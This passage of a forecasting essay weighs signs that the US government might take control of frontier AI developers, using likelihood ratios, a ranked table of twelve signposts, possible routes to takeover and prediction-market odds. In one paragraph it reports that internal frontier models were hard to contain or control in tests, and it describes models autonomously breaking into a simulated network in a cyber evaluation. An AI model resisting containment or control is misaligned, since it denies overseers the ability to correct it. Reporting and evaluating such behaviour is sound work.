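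The Cairo Review article also came out after the June withdrawal of Fable 5, so its early stages partly describe what had already happened. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a real forecast. It predicted roughly correctly that the military would use frontier models more. But it also predicted that China would start to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, and no public evidence suggests that China did. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The dates in the story are therefore a better guide to the order of events than to their timing.

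Most of the steps toward control of OpenBrain would also be secret. The public would not see the options memo or the DPA plan, and eight months pass between the memo and the Oversight Committee. The best public clue in that time might be the clearance rule, because some foreign employees and people worried about AI safety lose their jobs over it.

### What could speed things up

The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington into operational integration or beyond: a model that crosses a widely recognized capability threshold, a loss of visibility, military dependence and a geopolitical shock.

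The capability trigger has the strongest evidence. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities.

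OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, whereas in June it had delayed GPT-5.6 for 12 days at the government's request. A model can evidently cross a serious threshold and still go on sale, so this trigger does not lead directly to a government takeover.

The visibility trigger would be met if officials learned too late about a major training run or jump in capability, or could not evaluate it independently. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, those models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The companies may have briefed officials about the models. But the early access in Trump's June framework depends on a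 planned release, so it may never begin for a model that stays inside the company.

The US government can test some Chinese models more easily than unreleased American ones. Its testing center, CAISI, has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and assessed Kimi K3's cyber abilities with its British counterpart, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The developers of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 publish the weights, so CAISI needs no permission to test them. Officials depend on the developer, its employees or its suppliers to learn about an unreleased American model. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators", citing Amazon's role in the Fable 5 case.

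Evidence of military dependence is mixed. Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA, but the Pentagon has been replacing Claude with other suppliers' models. The Pentagon seems to depend more on having some frontier model than on any one developer. That would change if a single company got far ahead, as OpenBrain does in the story, where its competitors are three to nine months behind.

The geopolitical trigger could be a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival had combined frontier models with its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes a warning from Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, that Beijing "may be closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope". But by one more recent estimate, the American lead had grown to nine months by November. A Chinese company could still cause a shock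 by publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, because nobody could then withdraw them.

### The likelihood ratio

The updating rule for signposts multiplies the old odds by the chance of a sign on the way to a takeover, divided by its chance otherwise. Statisticians call this fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer again starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A large military contract might appear in 80% of takeovers and 40% of other cases, a ratio of 2:

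new odds = 1/19 × 80/40 = 2/19, or a probability of about 10%

An order moving AI chips to a government project might appear in 50% of takeovers and 1% of other cases, a ratio of 50:

new odds = 1/19 × 50/1 = 50/19, or a probability of about 72%

The same calculation applies when a sign does not appear. If there is no military contract, the ratio is 20% ÷ 60%, and the probability falls from 5% to about 1.7%. If there is no chip order, the ratio is 50% ÷ 99%, and the probability falls only to about 2.6%. The absence of the more common sign, the contract, is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of a chip order, even though a chip order is the stronger evidence when it does appear.

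The likelihood ratio for each sign is hard to estimate. History gives some idea of how often a sign appears without a takeover. For example, the government has bought shares in about 30 companies without coming to run most of them. The R Street Institute argues that every major technological revolution eventually leads to calls for far-reaching political control. If so, calls for nationalization would appear almost every time, whether or not a takeover followed, and their likelihood ratio would be close to 1. How often a sign appears before a takeover is mostly guesswork, because there are no past takeovers of frontier developers.

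Barnett and Scher describe a US national project as one of four possible paths. In the others, the government keeps regulating AI lightly, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, or countries agree to halt frontier development. A government preparing for a halt would also want to track chips, guard model weights and inspect training runs. These measures are good evidence that officials are becoming more involved, but they don't show whether officials want to run AI development or stop it.

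The most tempting mistake is to multiply the ratios of signs that share a cause. Suppose a cyberattack leads to an executive order, a congressional hearing and a bill within a month, and each would have a ratio of 3 on its own. Multiplying them gives 27, which would raise the probability from 5% to about 59%.

But once the order is out, Congress would probably hold a hearing anyway. Say it does so in 90% of takeovers and 85% of other cases, and a bill then follows in 60% and 55%. The combined ratio is:

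3 × 90/85 × 60/55 ≈ 3.5

That raises the probability only to about 15%. The same caution applies to June 2026. The executive order, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the delay of GPT-5.6 all came within four weeks, amid the same alarm about AI and hacking. Counting them as three independent signs would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Ranking the signs

The table ranks twelve signs from strongest to weakest. The order, frequencies and warning times are judgments. "Takeover" means full state control of at least one frontier developer. The warning time is how long the public might have between the sign and a takeover.

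| Sign | Has it happened? | How common is it without a takeover? | Likely warning | What would make it stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A developer has to keep its newest weights and training staff at a government site | No public case | Almost unknown | Weeks | A ban on working on the model anywhere else |
| 2. The government orders cloud companies to move AI chips to a project it has chosen | No | Very rare | Weeks to months | No end date |
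| 3. Officials gain a veto over training runs, by law or through a golden share | No, though one draft bill would allow limits on capability growth | Rare | Months | No published criteria and no appeal |
| 4. Congress funds an AGI program | No | Rare | One to two years | Officials choose the model and the team |
| 5. Congress restores the DPA power to requisition property | No | Rare | Months to years | Wording that covers data centers or weights |
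| 6. A compulsory order makes a developer supply a model on terms it has refused | Threatened in February 2026, then dropped | Uncommon | Months | An order to retrain the model |
| 7. Officials stop or delay a release | Yes, in June 2026 | Fairly common for risky products | Months to years | The government goes on using the model itself |
| 8. Most of a developer's researchers need security clearances | No public case | Common among defense contractors | Months to years | Foreign researchers have to leave |
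| 9. The government takes a small, passive stake in a developer | No, only reported talks | Common in other industries | Years, if a takeover follows at all | Rights over weights, training or the choice of executives |
| 10. National laboratories build large AI computers | Yes, for the Genesis Mission | Very common | Years | An AGI goal with its own budget |
| 11. Developers sign military contracts or agree to voluntary tests | Yes | Very common | Years | Terms that let officials direct training |
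| 12. Commentators or advisers call for a takeover | Yes | Nearly universal | Too uncertain to estimate | A call from the developers' own regulator, with a budget request |

As a rough guess, the top three signs have likelihood ratios above 20, so any one of them should raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a takeover from 5% to about 50%. Signs 6 to 8 probably have ratios between 2 and 5. The last four, in their ordinary form, have ratios close to 1.

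The strongest signs give the least warning, since a government that has moved a developer's weights and staff to a guarded site has almost finished taking control. The signs in the middle of the table are more useful to someone who wants time to respond. A second forced withdrawal, or a DPA order on terms that a developer had refused, would give Congress or the courts months to act.

Bills that mention nationalization are among the weakest signs, unless they give officials a new power. The Cairo Review interprets such wording in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn as an early marker of contingency planning, not an immediate policy plan. That seems right, but legislators plan for many things that never happen.

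The Genesis Mission ranks low as evidence partly because it still gets its models from private companies. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, one of these companies, Reflection, will supply open models that the national laboratories can customize with their own data, and will use the Energy Department's computers for the mission's research projects. The arrangement would be much stronger evidence if the department began deciding which general-purpose model Reflection trains next.

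### Three routes with different first signs

State control could grow gradually, arrive suddenly in an emergency, or come with a financial rescue. The signs would appear in a different order in each case, so an observer who watches for only one route could miss the others.

The Cairo Review describes gradual control as the most likely outcome in the United States. Developers would come to resemble defense contractors, with private owners, secret projects, cleared staff and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. The first signs would be contract terms and delayed releases, which look like ordinary business. Tracking what a developer can refuse the government from year to year would reveal more than any single event. For example, a developer might give officials notice of a release in the first year, wait for their approval in the second, and change its training plans at their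 request in the third.

We can't rely on the government taking these steps first, because when it rescued AIG it took almost 80% of the company without any partial measures beforehand. Some people still doubt that it could skip them. One commenter in the online discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, the essay in which Cheng and Katzke set out the term, argues that even very fast AI progress would not surprise politicians so much that they went straight from ordinary regulation to total nationalization.

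In an emergency, the event that caused the takeover might be the only early sign. A DPA order diverting AI chips could produce what Hastings-Woodhouse calls a "de-facto ban on frontier training runs outside of a government project". Experts disagree about how likely this is, especially without support from Congress or the courts. Before an emergency, an observer could look for preparations, such as a government inventory of AI chips, standby agreements with cloud companies, or secure data centers with no announced user. All of these also have innocent uses, so the four triggers may give better warning.

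The first signs of a financial rescue would appear in the business news, and a government takeover could follow quickly. AIG's chief executive first raised the possibility of emergency help about seven weeks before the government took over the company. As of December 2026, a rescue looks unlikely for the leading developers because investors have just put large sums into both Anthropic and OpenAI.

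Supporters of public ownership disagree about whether the government should wait until AI companies need rescuing. Schneier and Sanders want the state to step in if investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ackerman wants it to take the companies whatever their condition and give the owners "$20 and bus fare", a phrase from his subtitle. Financial trouble would therefore be a useful warning of a takeover like the one Schneier and Sanders propose, but not of Ackerman's confiscation. A campaign for confiscation would have to win over Congress first, which would leave a much longer public trail.

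The routes can also combine. Suppose Lakeside has accepted government contracts for several years, and most of its researchers have security clearances. These signs mean little on their own. But if Lakeside then ran out of money, officials would already know its systems and could take charge far more easily than at a company they had never worked with.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasting sites let people bet on events or submit probabilities. Their forecasts about nationalization range from 12% to 79%, mostly because the questions are about different things.

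On Kalshi, people bet real money on the question "Will the US government take control of any AI company or project before 2030?" A yes requires the government to have "taken operational control of any private AI company or project". The price implied a probability of 37% on March 18, 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and 40% in early June, according to Octagon AI. But traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by then, each paying one dollar to whoever is right, so the whole market amounted to $419. In April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later, with no obvious cause.

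The wording is also very broad. "Any" company includes small ones, so the answer would be yes if the government took over a single startup with a dangerous biology model, even though that would have little to do with who runs AGI development.

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities without betting. A Metaculus question (2025) about whether Washington will take over an American AI developer or project before 2029 stood at 20% in November 2025, with 82 forecasters. An older Metaculus question, about whether the first AGI will come from a nationalized organization, stood at 12% in December 2024, with 69 forecasters. The older question is more directly about AGI, but its answer might still be no if a private company built the first AGI and lost control of it to the government a month later.

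Manifold uses play money and gives the most detailed definitions. In September 2025, Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave a 78% chance of "soft nationalization" and a 47% chance of "hard nationalization" for at least one frontier developer by 2030. Coinrithm's copy of the market showed 79% for soft nationalization in June 2026, with 12 forecasters.

Soft nationalization requires some government control in two of three areas (management, operations and finance), and one measure is enough in each area. A permanent government liaison with broad oversight powers would count for management, and compulsory security clearances for certain researchers would count for operations. A developer subject to both could still decide for itself what to train and when to release it. The high figure is therefore a forecast of closer government involvement, which is much more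 likely than full state control.

Hard nationalization requires either majority ownership with voting rights or "comprehensive control". Comprehensive control would normally require most of four conditions: staff become federal employees with clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, all research is secret and state-owned, and the government is the only legal distributor of the company's products. This definition could exclude the easiest form of takeover, in which the developer stays private but officials can overrule it.

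The 47% also fits poorly with another Manifold market, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which covers government "ownership or control" of a major AI developer and stood at 23% in the same month. The later deadline and different definitions could explain part of the gap, but with so few traders, much of it is probably noise.

These figures all date from June 2026 or earlier, so they don't reflect the autumn's reports about powerful internal models or the December cyber results. They give little reason to prefer an estimate of 20% over one of 40%. They are also hard to compare with Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because the government could start such a project without taking control of any company. None of these questions is about whether officials will be able to overrule a leading developer on what it trains next.
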